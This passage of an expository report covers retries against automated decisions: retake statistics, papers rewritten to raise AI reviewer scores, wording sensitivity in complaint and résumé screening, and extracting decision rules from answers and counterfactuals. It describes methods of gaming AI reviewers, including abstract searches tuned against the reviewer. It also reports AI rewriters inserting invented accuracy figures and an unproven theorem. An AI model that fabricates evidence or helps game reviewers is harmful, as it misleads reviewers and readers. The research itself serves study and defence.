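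*Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (Ling, Sen and Ziani, 2026) models how students respond to these rules. Part of any high score is luck, and superscoring lets a student combine their luckiest section results from different sittings, so it inflates scores more than counting the best single sitting does. In the basic version of the model, it also reduces preparation for the first sitting, since students can keep a good section and redo the other. But it helps students who have little time, because they can study for one subject at a time. Some able students apply under superscoring who would not apply under the best-sitting rule. Which rule gives the university the better class depends on how many such students there are.

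Ling and colleagues also tried to correct for the luck. One correction subtracts the average gain from luck for the student's number of attempts. Another averages the best and worst scores, giving the best more weight. If the best counts for three quarters, scores of 1,300 and 1,200 become 1,275, so retaking carries some risk. Using SAT data from 2025, they simulated 10,000 students and a university that admits the top 5%. The university wrongly rejected 76% of the most able students from the poorest fifth of families under both best-sitting and superscoring. That fell to 64% when the worst score also counted and 52% with the penalty per attempt. Only about 25 of the simulated top students came from that fifth, so small differences between rules mean little. Still, both corrections left out most of these students, because poorer students could also afford less preparation. A third correction,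 which adjusted scores by wealth group, reduced the share wrongly rejected to 16%.

*Best vs. All* (Kannan, Niu and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler model, in which some students can afford two tests and others only one, and the two groups are equally able. If the test is right 90% of the time and students report only their best result, being able to retake it raises an unqualified student's chance of admission from 10% to 19% and lowers a qualified student's risk of rejection from 10% to 1%. If students must report every result, the college in the model ends up considering only the first. Students who can retake the test decide whether to do so based on which choice makes them look stronger, so the later result stops being informative. Both groups then have the same chances of admission, and the admitted class is better than under the best-result rule.

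The drawback is that a qualified student who has one bad day is rejected. The result also depends on students being unable to hide an attempt, which a testing company can ensure more easily than a website where anyone can open a second account.

At Bar-Ilan, the last sitting counted. Staff granted every request for another sitting, and 54 students retook at least one examination. Between the first and last sittings, the median score change was a gain of 11 points. The score rose in 45 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. Sarne and colleagues warn against taking these gains as evidence of learning. Students mostly asked for a retake after a low score. A low score is partly bad luck, so the next one tends to be higher even if the student knows no more than before, an effect called regression to the mean.

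Chance affected students' scores mainly through the examination, not the marking. When the AI grader marked the same transcript five times, its scores typically stayed within one point of each other. But a student's scores in two different examinations had a correlation of only 0.31, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The two examinations covered different exercises, so the low correlation partly reflects real differences in what the student understood. Re-marking the same transcript would have gained these students almost nothing, while a new examination with different questions could change their grade considerably.

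Allowing more attempts can also make each attempt worse. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Granting Multiple Tries* (Kortemeyer, 2014) compared four semesters of a university physics course in which instructors allowed different numbers of tries at each homework problem.

| Tries allowed | Problems solved | Problems abandoned | Ran out of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
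| 20 | 97.0% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 99 | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

After the first one or two tries, the number of problems that students solved fell by about the same proportion with each further try. Independent tries with a fixed chance of success would produce that pattern, and Kortemeyer concluded that students were learning nothing from their earlier failures. They may still have learned something, because the students still trying after five failures probably found the problem harder than those who had already solved it, which could mask any improvement. The semesters also had different instructors, so the cap may not explain all of the difference. And the students were told only whether they were right or wrong, which is less than a refused applicant learns when given reasons.

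### Who makes the extra attempts

Any rule that rewards retrying helps the people who retry, and some groups retry more than others. According to ACT reports cited by Kannan and colleagues, 36% of students whose parents had not attended college retook the test, compared with 62% of students with a parent educated beyond a bachelor's degree. The gap existed even though the testing companies subsidise low-income students. In Ling and colleagues' simulation, 95.3% of the wealthiest fifth retook the test under superscoring, compared with 47.4% of the poorest fifth.

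In *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2020) measured how retaking the SAT affects scores and college enrolment. They compared students who scored just below a multiple of 100 with students who scored just above it. The two groups have almost the same ability, but those just below are more likely to retake. This avoids the bias in simply comparing students who retake with those who don't, since those groups differ in many other ways. Retaking substantially raised scores and made students more likely to enrol at a four-year college, particularly if they came from low-income families or under-represented minorities. Equal retake rates could close up to 10% of the enrolment gap between income groups.

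These findings are in tension with the advice to count only the first score. The students who gain most from a second attempt are less likely to make one, so an institution can either make retakes count for less or help more people take them. Operators of automated systems, unlike test centres, can also run every case several times themselves and combine the answers, so that nobody needs spare time, money or persistence to benefit. As the coin-toss example shows, this gives everyone an equal chance but doesn't necessarily make the decision more accurate.

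### Caps, fees and waiting periods

A low cap on attempts keeps most of the benefit of retries. In the first worked example, where attempts are independent and the best result counts, a cap of two lets through 495 qualified people and 95 unqualified ones. A cap of five would let through only five more qualified people but 110 more unqualified ones.

The effort of writing, which AI has reduced, also deterred weak applicants more than strong ones. Another attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success times the value of acceptance exceeds the cost of trying. If acceptance is worth $500 to an applicant and a new letter takes $100 worth of her time, she needs a chance above 20%. If applicants know roughly how strong their cases are, the qualified ones, with a 90% chance, will try again and the unqualified ones, with a 10% chance, will not. A second round then accepts 45 qualified people and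 no unqualified ones. If AI cuts the cost of a letter to $1, a retry is worthwhile at any chance above 0.2%. Everyone still rejected then uses all the attempts that the same cap allows, and 45 unqualified people get in as well.

Easy drafting weakens caps in other ways too. Naito points out that people can get around a limit by opening more accounts, so a cap needs verified identities. Even then, applicants limited to two submissions have a reason to put more into each one, and AI lets them add pages, claims and references with little effort. Reviewers can then have more to read even though the number of submissions stays fixed. In Naito's simulations, which again use assumed growth rates, a cap kept the reviewing load within capacity for 30 years if the work per submission did not grow. When it did grow, a cap combined with extra hurdles for unusually long or complex submissions typically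 delayed overload by only three years compared with adding reviewers alone.

To enforce a cap on attempts, a system has to recognise when two submissions concern the same case, which is hard when a language model can rewrite every sentence. A cap also counts all repeats equally, so someone who sends a missing payslip uses up an attempt just like someone who is only hoping for a different answer.

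Charging a fee would restore the $100 cost in the example, and with it the separation between strong and weak cases. But the same fee burdens some people more than others. Naito argues that a fee high enough to matter to a well-funded applicant would exclude many others. People also adapt to whatever the fee is based on. When the European Patent Office began charging more for applications with many claims (the numbered statements that define what a patent protects), applicants wrote fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

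A required wait takes the same amount of time from everyone, but it deters only submissions worth less to the sender than that time. Naito considers a scheme in which people must wait in person, with their identity checked, to send more submissions than their normal allowance. If an hour of someone's time is worth 30, a two-hour wait deters them from sending a speculative submission worth 50. A submission worth 10,000 would still be worth sending unless the wait exceeded about 330 hours, and a company could hire people to wait. The burden would fall hardest on disabled people, those in remote places and those in poorer countries. Naito does not recommend the scheme and offers it only to show that limits can work without judging content. A plain delay between attempts avoids the journey, but it hurts a family that needs benefits this week far more than someone testing the system at leisure.

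Turnitin's software compares students' writing with other texts. According to Turnitin's *Generating a new Similarity Report after resubmission*, a student gets three resubmissions with an immediate report on matching text, and after that must wait 24 hours for each new report. A student who starts two weeks before the deadline can therefore recheck a draft more than a dozen times, while one who starts the night before can recheck it only three times. An instructor who resubmits on a student's behalf uses up one of the student's attempts.

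Students using Clarity, Turnitin's writing tool for assignments, can submit up to three times in 24 hours if the instructor allows resubmission. Turnitin says each new version overwrites the previous one, along with its report, comments and grade, so only the last attempt counts. To see how the text changed between checks, an instructor has to save the earlier feedback before the student resubmits.

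## Rewording a submission until it passes

Rewording a refused submission gives it another chance to pass through random variation in scoring, as resubmitting it unchanged would, but the new wording may also raise the average score the system gives it. Research on rewording has to separate these two effects, because a score can rise by chance after an edit that had no effect on the average.

Suppose an AI reviewer scores a paper 2.5, 3 or 3.5 out of 5 with equal probability. If the author submits the paper twice without changing a word, the second score will be higher, lower or the same, each a third of the time. An author who edited the paper before resubmitting could easily credit the edits for a rise. The mistake is bigger when only disappointed authors try again, because of the same regression to the mean that affected the retakes at Bar-Ilan. Authors who first got 2.5 will average 3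 on their second attempt.

### Papers rewritten for AI reviewers

The best evidence on rewording comes from scientific peer review, because researchers can run an AI reviewer on public papers as often as they like. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment on 60 randomly chosen submissions to the ICLR conference. A language model rewrote each paper in a single pass, guided by an AI review of it. The rewriting cost about $0.25 a paper, and no person checked the results. The experiment covered all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models.

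Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10. Luck probably doesn't explain the average rise, because the papers were a random sample and their lucky and unlucky first scores should roughly cancel out. "Marginally below" the acceptance threshold and "marginally above" it are two points apart on the reviewers' scale, so a rise of 0.45 would matter mainly to papers that were already close to the threshold.

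Some of the rewrites also changed the papers' content. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer accounts of the paper's contributions. But one rewrite added a section of invented accuracy figures, and another added a theorem with no proof. The average gain in score therefore reflects fabrication as well as rewording.

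*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested a much smaller edit, changing only the abstract, which is about 3.5% of a typical conference paper. The main sample was 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI. For each paper, a program typically wrote 20 versions of the abstract, collected several AI reviews of each and kept the version with the best average score. The program rewrote abstracts in three ways: keeping the meaning exactly, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, or exaggerating the paper's contribution.

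Li, Zhang and colleagues then compared eight reviews of the original with eight of the final version, and counted a success only if the rise in score was statistically significant. With the best of the three methods for each paper, about 38% of papers succeeded. Their scores rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages leave out the papers on which the method failed, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.45 above.

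Reviewing each version eight times gives good but incomplete protection against rerun luck. A test at the usual 5% level passes up to 5% of useless edits, and three chances to pass raise that to at most 14%, still well below the 38%. The evidence is weaker for 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, where the researchers used only the method that writes a new abstract. It succeeded on four papers with Gemini and one with GPT-5.4 Mini, and chance alone could produce one success in 20. The journal papers were about twice as long, so the abstract made up a smaller share of the model's input.

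An earlier simulation, *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), had an AI reviewer score 100 ICLR papers written by people and 100 papers written by a language model on the same topics. A model revised papers that scored below 6 in response to the reviews and resubmitted them, up to five times. The first revision raised the average score of 35 human-written papers from 5.66 to 6.02, and that of 22 machine-written papers from 5.79 to 6.09. Every machine-written paper passed within two revisions, while 5% of the human-written ones still failed after five.

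As in the example of the disappointed authors, only low scorers were resubmitted, and the study measured their gains against those low first scores, so regression to the mean could account for a good part of the 0.3-point rise. In a separate test in *LLM-REVal*, a model polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. Scores rose with the share of the text polished, which is harder to explain by luck because chance variation would not produce larger gains for more polishing. Papers that started at 5.69 reached 5.94 once 40% of the text was polished.

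### What happens to papers nobody edited

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) measured the luck directly. They used 984 papers, about a third of them rejected, from ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for language-technology conferences. In each of ten rounds, the open model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and proposed one edit to it, and a further check threw out edits that broke the rules.

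The editor worked under three sets of rules. The first allowed only cosmetic changes, the second used looser instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues, and the third allowed the editor to invent evidence. As a control, Hatzel and colleagues had the model review the unedited papers ten times. The table compares each paper's score at the start and after ten rounds.

| Treatment | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
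|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, reruns only | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Looser instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Allowed to invent evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |

Scores rose for 36% of the papers after cosmetic edits, but this overstates the effect of the edits. When papers were rerun with no edits (first row), 27% rose and about as many fell. Subtracting the share that fell from the share that rose gives about −1 percentage point for reruns and about +14 for cosmetic edits, so the edits had a real but modest effect. The effect was larger for papers that the human process had rejected. Cosmetic edits raised 42% of those scores and lowered 19%, compared with 26% and 29% for reruns.

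The control is especially important here because this reviewer was inconsistent. When it reviewed each paper three times under the same instructions, it gave 79% of papers at least two different scores.

Allowing the editing model to invent evidence helped less than cosmetic editing, and its effect over the whole set did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance. The model mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had run and seldom altered the results. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the additions made the papers inconsistent, or that the model's safety training held it back. A person willing to fabricate results might do better, so this is weak evidence that fabrication doesn't help.

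The looser instructions produced no clear gain, although Baumann and colleagues had found one with similar instructions. Theirs also invited the model to add missing comparisons and analysis, an invitation Hatzel and colleagues removed. Baumann's model rewrote the whole paper at once, while the editor in *Review Arcade* could make at most ten separate edits. Baumann's scale also ran from 1 to 10 in tenths of a point, which can register small shifts that *Review Arcade*'s half points from 1 to 5 would hide.

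The abstract study got large gains from a tiny edit, probably because its program kept a new abstract only if the AI reviewer had scored it higher. The editor in *Review Arcade* read the reviews but kept its edits whether or not they raised the score. Polishing alone therefore seems to help a little, but testing many versions against a reviewer's scores seems to help considerably more.

### Complaints with the same facts

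Conferences judge writing as part of a submission, but a bank customer's right to a refund shouldn't depend on how she writes. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested whether AI decisions do, using 1,000 real complaints from the US consumer finance regulator's public database. Two language models each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles imitated people who differed in age, education, social status and home area, such as a young city-dweller with a high-school education. Three systems then decided whether the bank should do nothing, take a non-monetary step or pay money. They were the language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text.

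Priest measured the flip rate as the chance that the same complaint, written in two styles, would get different decisions about money. It was 3.8% for GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6 to 3.3% for Jev. These rates are low partly because most complaints receive no money in any style. For 14.6% of complaints, GPT-4o-mini awarded money to some of the 36 versions but not others. A complainant who could send all 36 and keep the best answer would win money at least 14.6% of the time, compared with 8.6% for a single version. With GPT-5-mini, the figures are 22.9% and 11.4%, so trying every style would at least double the success rate.

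Some of this variation is noise between runs. When GPT-4o-mini was rerun on the same texts on a later day, it chose a different remedy for 2.8% of them. That figure includes changes among all three remedies, so it can't be subtracted directly from the 3.8%. Jev's probabilities allow a cleaner comparison. Rerunning the same text shifted about 2 percentage points of probability between remedies, while switching between two rewrites shifted about 9.

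On average, the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status people did slightly better, but no gap between groups in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. These averages can hide changed decisions because gains and losses within a group cancel out. Steady overall accuracy hid changed decisions in the same way when models graded submissions in groups.

Sounding educated is therefore not very useful to a complainant. Imitated background explained only about 1.6% of the variation in Jev's monetary probability among versions of the same complaint. Which of the two models wrote the rewrite explained 47%, and another 39% came mostly from the particular wording. A complainant's choice of writing assistant may matter more than the kind of person she sounds like, though she has no obvious way to know in advance which assistant will help.

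Facts had far more influence than style. Priest created two versions of each of 200 complaints. The stronger version described a documented bank error and a dollar loss, while the weaker one made the problem the customer's own fault or part of the agreed terms. GPT-4o-mini awarded money for the stronger version 91.5 percentage points more often. Across the three systems, the difference between stronger and weaker facts was 49 to 387 times the largest gap between style groups. This comparison uses group averages, so it understates how much new wording can change one person's result, but it does show that the systems responded to the content of the complaints and not just their tone.

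Some rewrites changed the facts. Two other models compared a sample of rewrites with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, and they rarely flagged the same ones. These errors do not explain most of the flips. After Priest removed every rewrite that either model had flagged or that had altered a dollar amount, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was still 94% of what it had been.

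### Résumés with the same evidence

Flip rates are much higher in research on résumés, though the test is also harsher. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented six candidates for each of 17 occupations: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They wrote each résumé as bullet points, then made four more versions. One added redundant summaries, one turned the bullets into paragraphs, one had an AI-polished tone and one had the jumbled layout that software can produce when it extracts text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that lost required facts or added unsupported skills.

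Chen and Xiao had six small open models score each résumé separately, then compared the scores to see which candidate in a pair ranked higher. When both résumés in a pair changed from bullet points to the same new format, the outcome changed in 28.5 to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Even the most accurate setup, which ranked the stronger candidate higher 78% of the time, had outcomes that changed in 29.6% of comparisons.

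A comparison between two candidates is easier to reverse than a decision against a fixed threshold. If they score 70 and 71, a two-point change to either score can reverse their order. A fifth of the pairs had equally qualified candidates, and the count includes cases where a tie became a narrow lead. Chen and Xiao also report no reruns of unchanged résumés, so the share of changes caused by wording is unknown. The models have at most eight billion parameters and are a poor guide to the systems that large employers use now.

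The test may understate the value of rewording, though, because both candidates' résumés changed in the same way. Any bonus that a model gave to all polished prose would cancel out. A candidate who polishes her résumé while her rivals don't would keep that bonus.

Outcomes can depend on presentation details that applicants may never notice. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, jumbled layout changed more outcomes (47%) than AI polishing (40%). An applicant might get a different result by saving the same résumé in another file format. Not every surface detail has such an effect. *Can AI Judge You?* found little or no bias in any of four models from changing names associated with race, ethnicity or caste while keeping qualifications fixed.

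Chen and Xiao also ran two traditional keyword-matching programs, whose outcomes changed in only 4% and 5% of comparisons. The programs were stable largely because the rewritten résumés kept the keywords, but they ranked the stronger candidate higher less than half the time.

### Whether a higher score means better writing

Authors could reasonably object that a clearer paper deserves a higher score. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can improve readability, but point out that their rewrites contained no new experiments and had no human oversight. They also found that rewriting made papers more alike, so widespread rewriting could push scientists towards whatever style the reviewing model prefers.

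The abstract study gives some evidence against the clarity explanation. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, even though the experiments were the same. If readers had only found the new abstracts clearer, presentation scores should have risen most. Li, Zhang and colleagues also measured fluency by how predictable the text was to an older language model, and found no improvement. But predictable text isn't necessarily clear, and a new abstract might explain a method better in less predictable words. Clarity might also raise soundness scores, since a reader who understands a method better may rightly find it sounder.

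The results for cosmetic edits are harder to interpret. In *Review Arcade*, the editor often reorganised text as well as clarifying sentences, and better organisation can help a human reader a lot. However, a small rise in the AI score is weak evidence that a paper got better. The best AI reviewing setup missed the average human score by 0.65 points on the five-point scale, while guessing 2.5 for every paper would have missed by 0.68.

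Human judgments of whether AI reviews improve papers are mixed. In *LLM-REVal*, people checked whether revisions to machine-written papers had fixed the problems that AI reviewers raised. They found improvement in 81 of the 174 problems that editing could address. This supports the idea that AI reviews can help authors improve a text, although a model had predicted these papers' experimental results without running any experiments.

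In the same study, people compared 15 pairs of papers in which the AI reviewer most strongly preferred the machine-written one. They chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written one 33.3%. The pairs were few and chosen for their extreme scores, so the result can't show how often people and AI reviewers disagree in general. But it suggests that some of the style that raises an AI reviewer's scores would not impress a person. Hatzel and colleagues call for a direct test, in which human reviewers would judge both the original and edited versions of many papers.

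Even if the wording would not sway human reviewers directly, it could influence them through an AI review. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could sway the editors who read them. Repeated reviews of the new abstracts also tended to agree more closely, so the higher score would look more trustworthy to an editor who checked it by running the review again.

### Edits tuned to another model

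An author often doesn't know which model will judge the paper, so it matters whether wording that raises one model's score also raises another's. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested abstracts tuned to one reviewer on larger models, on another company's models and under different reviewing instructions. The abstracts succeeded less often, but when they did, scores rose by about as much as before. Baumann and colleagues used only OpenAI models to rewrite papers, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored more of the papers higher after rewriting than lower. OpenAI's models tended to give larger increases, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour text like their own. Hatzel and colleagues used a single model for editing and reviewing, so their results don't show whether gains carry over to other models.

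If edits transfer even some of the time, a cap on submissions is much less effective, because an author can try 20 abstracts on a publicly available model and submit only the best one. The conference sees only that attempt. The search cost about $1 and took five minutes per paper, so most authors could afford it, and a larger budget may raise scores further. For one paper on which the normal search had failed to produce a significant gain, a search with about 17 times the budget added roughly another point to the score.

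### One standard style for everyone

An operator could try to remove the advantage of good wording by having a model rewrite every submission in the same style before the system decides. Priest tested this on 500 of the complaints, each in 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote them all in plain, neutral and polite language with events in chronological order. This adds only one model call per complaint, about the same size as the call that makes the decision.

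When GPT-4o-mini then decided the remedies, standardisation shrank the gap between college and high-school styles by 94% on the three-step remedy scale, and the gap between high and low social status by 87%. For money alone, the status gap shrank less, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points. The system still responded to differences in the strength of the facts about as much as before. Priest repeated the test on 100 complaints in a single day to rule out changes in the model, but the sample was too small to confirm the reductions.

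The same rewriting failed with Jev. Jev slightly favoured older and college-educated styles before standardisation, and younger and high-school styles by nearly as much afterwards. Traces of the original vocabulary had survived the rewriting, so Jev could still respond to them. An operator who tested standardisation on one model and then applied it to another could therefore introduce a new bias while believing the old one was gone.

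Standardisation also did not make individual decisions clearly more stable with either model. The standardiser in effect reworded each of the 36 differently worded complaints once more, producing texts that were closer in style but still differed in wording. A complainant who rewrites and resends her letter can still get a different standard version and a different answer.

Priest also tried three standard styles and took a majority vote among the three decisions. The chance that two versions of a complaint got different monetary decisions fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev, at three times the cost. A vote among three decisions could reduce variation a little even if all three used the same style, so the variety of styles may not have caused the drop.

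The standardiser can also damage a case. At least one of the two checking models flagged a potentially important factual change in 6.5% of the standardised texts, though both flagged a change in only 0.2%. If a changed date or amount led to a refusal, the complainant would not find the error by rereading her own letter. The standard versions were less emotional than the originals, and signs of distress can alert a bank to a vulnerable customer who needs help. Priest recommends giving the standard version only to the automated system and keeping the complainant's own words for the case record and any human review.

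## Learning the decision rule from its answers

An author who tests 20 abstracts on an AI reviewer learns which one scores best, but not necessarily why. By comparing the answers systematically, she could work out part of the rule that produced them. With enough answers, she could build a copy of the system that predicts its decisions on papers she hasn't submitted. This is called model extraction, and the copy would let her test further versions without using up attempts.

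### Finding a single cut-off

Suppose a benefit agency accepts anyone whose income is at or below a secret limit, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,000,000. Someone who can submit any income starts with 500,000. If the agency accepts, the limit is at least 500,000, and if it refuses, the limit is lower, so either answer rules out about half the range. The person then submits the middle of the remaining range and repeats the process. Twenty answers can distinguish 2^20 = 1,048,576 possibilities, which is enough to find the limit to the dollar. With ten more, the person could find it to a tenth of a cent, if the agency used limits that precise.

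A person with a real case usually needs fewer probes. The applicant to the hypothetical lender, who earns $50,000 and owes $15,000, already knows that $50,000 is too little. If she is confident that $100,000 would be enough, she can use six answers to find the income she needs, $60,000, to the nearest $1,000. But the $60,000 figure holds only for someone with her debt.

### Rules with several features

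The income she found is one point on the lender's decision boundary, which is a straight line, so she needs a second point to determine it. She could repeat the search with a debt of $10,000 and find that the income she needs falls to $50,000. Since $5,000 less debt lowers the income she needs by $10,000, each $1,000 of debt counts as much as $2,000 of income. Extending the line to zero debt gives a required income of $30,000. She now knows the whole boundary without having seen a score. For a rule that adds up ten features, she would need ten such points, or about 200 answers at 20 per point.

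Exact scores make the rule much easier to learn. In the earlier example, three scores (20, 21 and 18) were enough to work out both of the lender's weights. With ten features, eleven scores would be enough. The threshold is then the only unknown, and another 20 yes-or-no answers are usually enough to find it.

Much of the early research concerned spam. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who can send test messages and observe which ones the filter blocks. She wants a change that gets her message through with little effort, and she can find one without learning the whole rule. If the filter scores messages by a weighted sum of continuous features, she can change only the feature that shifts the score most per unit of effort. For the loan applicant that would be debt, which counts double, as long as paying off $1,000 is no harder than earning $1,000 more. Lowd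 and Meek proved that the spammer can get as close as she likes to the change requiring the least effort, and that halving the permitted error adds only a fixed number of test messages.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to companies that sell predictions online. Such services often return a probability with each answer, and a probability can reveal as much as a score. Logistic regression, a common method in lending, converts a weighted sum into a probability p. Anyone who knows p can recover the sum by computing ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A lender that uses this method and shows applicants "a 62% chance of approval" is therefore disclosing their scores, apart from rounding.

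### Why one piece of advice can reveal the whole boundary

A counterfactual explanation can reveal more than a score. Suppose the lender tells each refused applicant which accepted profile is closest to hers, measured in a straight line on the chart of income and debt. That profile is the point where a circle expanding from her position first touches the boundary. A line that touches a circle at one point is at right angles to the radius there, so the step from her position to that profile meets the boundary at a right angle. The direction of the step therefore shows how the boundary slopes.

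For the applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 15 (in thousands), the closest accepted profile has an income of 52 and a debt of 11, so the lender advises her to earn $2,000 more and owe $4,000 less. These changes, +2 and −4, are in the same proportion as the lender's weights, +1 and −2. She can therefore recover the whole rule from one refusal letter, because applying those weights to the advised profile gives the threshold, 52 − 2 × 11 = 30.

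The same calculation works for any number of features:

weights = advised profile − original profile

threshold = the advised profile's score under those weights

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one closest counterfactual is enough to recover any linear rule when the lender uses Euclidean distance or another smooth distance measure. The recovered numbers may be a multiple of the lender's own, but the rule accepts and refuses exactly the same people.

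The result changes if the lender adds up the changes instead, so that $2,000 of income and $4,000 of debt count as a total change of 6. Profiles at the same distance from the applicant now form a diamond. As the diamond grows, it first touches the boundary at a corner, where her income is still 50 and her debt is 10. Lines with many different slopes can pass through that corner without cutting into the diamond. When the lender advises her to pay off $5,000, she therefore learns one point on the boundary and that debt counts at least as much as income, but not how much more. Otto and colleagues show that for measures like this one, one more counterfactual than the number of features is normally enough.

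| What the system returns | Answers that reveal the boundary, 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | about 40 | about 200 |
| Exact score, with a published threshold | 3 | 11 |
| Closest accepted profile, by total change | 3 | 11 |
| Closest accepted profile, by ordinary distance | 1 | 1 |

These results are for ideal systems, and they require the user to know how the lender measures distance, including any rescaling of dollars and years to make them comparable. The proofs also assume that every feature can take any value and that the advice is exactly the closest. Real forms contain categories such as type of employment, some facts about a person can't change, and software often gives advice that is only approximately the closest.

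### Copying trees and neural networks

Many systems use rules other than a weighted sum, such as decision trees or random forests. A decision tree is a series of tests on single features, such as whether assets exceed a limit, so its boundary consists of horizontal and vertical steps. A random forest combines the votes of many trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents a method that copies both kinds of model exactly by dividing the chart into rectangles until each contains only one answer.

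Suppose an agency accepts people with incomes up to $40,000 and assets up to $120,000, and its form allows incomes up to $100,000 and assets up to $200,000. The first query is at the centre of the chart, with an income of $50,000 and assets of $100,000. The agency refuses it and returns an income of $40,000 as the closest change that would reverse the decision. That income divides the chart in two. A query on the higher-income side shows that every profile there is refused, so that side needs no more queries. A query at the centre of the other side is accepted, and the agency returns the nearest refusal, just above $120,000 in assets. This divides the lower-income side into two rectangles, and one query in each confirms that it has a single answer. These five queries are enough to copy the rule with certainty.

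Khouna and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending. Copying a forest of 100 trees took about 130 queries on average, although the forest contained nearly 7,000 decision points and endpoints. Earlier methods reached 98 to 100% agreement with the original after 3,000 queries, but the researchers had fixed that number in advance, so those methods may have needed fewer. With the new method, copying a forest ten times as large took only about 2.4 times as many queries, because many of its trees repeated each other's divisions.

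COMPAS is an easy target, though, because it has only five features, each with a limited set of values. In the worst case, accepted and refused profiles alternate like the squares of a chessboard, and no method of this kind can avoid checking every square. Five features with ten dividing lines each would give 11^5 = 161,051 squares. The method also needs the system to find the closest profile with the opposite decision inside any rectangle the user chooses. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that real explanation services rarely offer this.

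Ordinary counterfactuals still make a model much easier to copy. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) copied neural networks by sending random profiles and training a smaller network on the replies. On a consumer credit dataset, the copy agreed with the original on 80% of test cases after 50 queries when each reply included a counterfactual. Without counterfactuals, it took more than 1,000 queries to reach the same level of agreement.

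A copy's rate of agreement with the original system can be misleading when the original gives one answer most of the time. If a lender refuses 80% of applicants, a copy that refuses everyone agrees with it 80% of the time. An approximate copy is also probably least reliable near the boundary between approval and refusal, where an applicant would most want to use it.

Magara and colleagues measured how much explanations help someone copy a model, beyond what that person could work out without them. They studied explanations that rank the features behind a decision and sometimes give a range, such as "income between $30,000 and $45,000". Across six datasets and five kinds of model, copiers could make at most 100 or 1,000 queries and received a probability with every answer.

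| What the copier used besides probabilities | Average agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% |
| Ranking of features | 69.6% |
| Ranking and ranges from the explanations | 76.3% |
| Ranges estimated from the copier's own data | 76.8% |
| The same, with a better search | 80.1% |

The rankings gave no consistent advantage. The ranges did help, but the explanation software sets them by dividing ordinary customers' data into quarters, so a copier with a few realistic examples can estimate them. In one crop-classification task, withholding the ranges cut agreement from 80.4% to 39.5%, but a copier that estimated its own ranges and used the better search reached 91.6%. The gains were limited to data with continuous features. On purely categorical data, the new method did slightly worse than the older one.

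These results fit the findings on counterfactuals. A copier can estimate the ends of an income range from general population statistics, but not a closest counterfactual, because that is a point on the particular lender's decision boundary. An operator that removed all explanations would therefore deprive applicants of feature rankings that barely help a copier, and would still be exposed to copying if it returned precise probabilities.

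### Probing one case or mapping the whole rule

The applicant who uses six probes to find the income she needs keeps her real debt in every one and stops when she has her answer. Someone mapping the rule has to vary every feature, including in combinations that describe no real person, so their probes would spread across the chart rather than cluster around one person's circumstances, as hers would. One false profile doesn't show that someone is copying the rule, because the applicant may also send a few invented figures, such as an income she doesn't have yet.

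The number of queries is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. If a system uses a linear rule and shows a refused applicant the closest profile it would accept, measured by Euclidean distance, she can reconstruct the rule from that one answer. She has this information even if she applied once, honestly, and never does the calculation. When a system answers only yes or no, an unlucky person with a complicated case might send more submissions than a skilled copier who needs one more point on the decision boundary.

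Pooling answers blurs the difference further, because people can map a rule together without planning to. Suppose two members of an online forum post their results from the invented lender. One earned $50,000, owed $15,000 and was refused; the other earned $54,000, owed $12,000 and got the loan. Readers who know that the rule is linear can conclude that the same change again, to $58,000 in earnings and $9,000 in debt, will also get the loan. Otto and colleagues give a method for finding every profile whose result follows from a given set of answers, even when nobody chose the questions. With hundreds of truthful posts, forum members could learn much of the boundary even though each applied only once.

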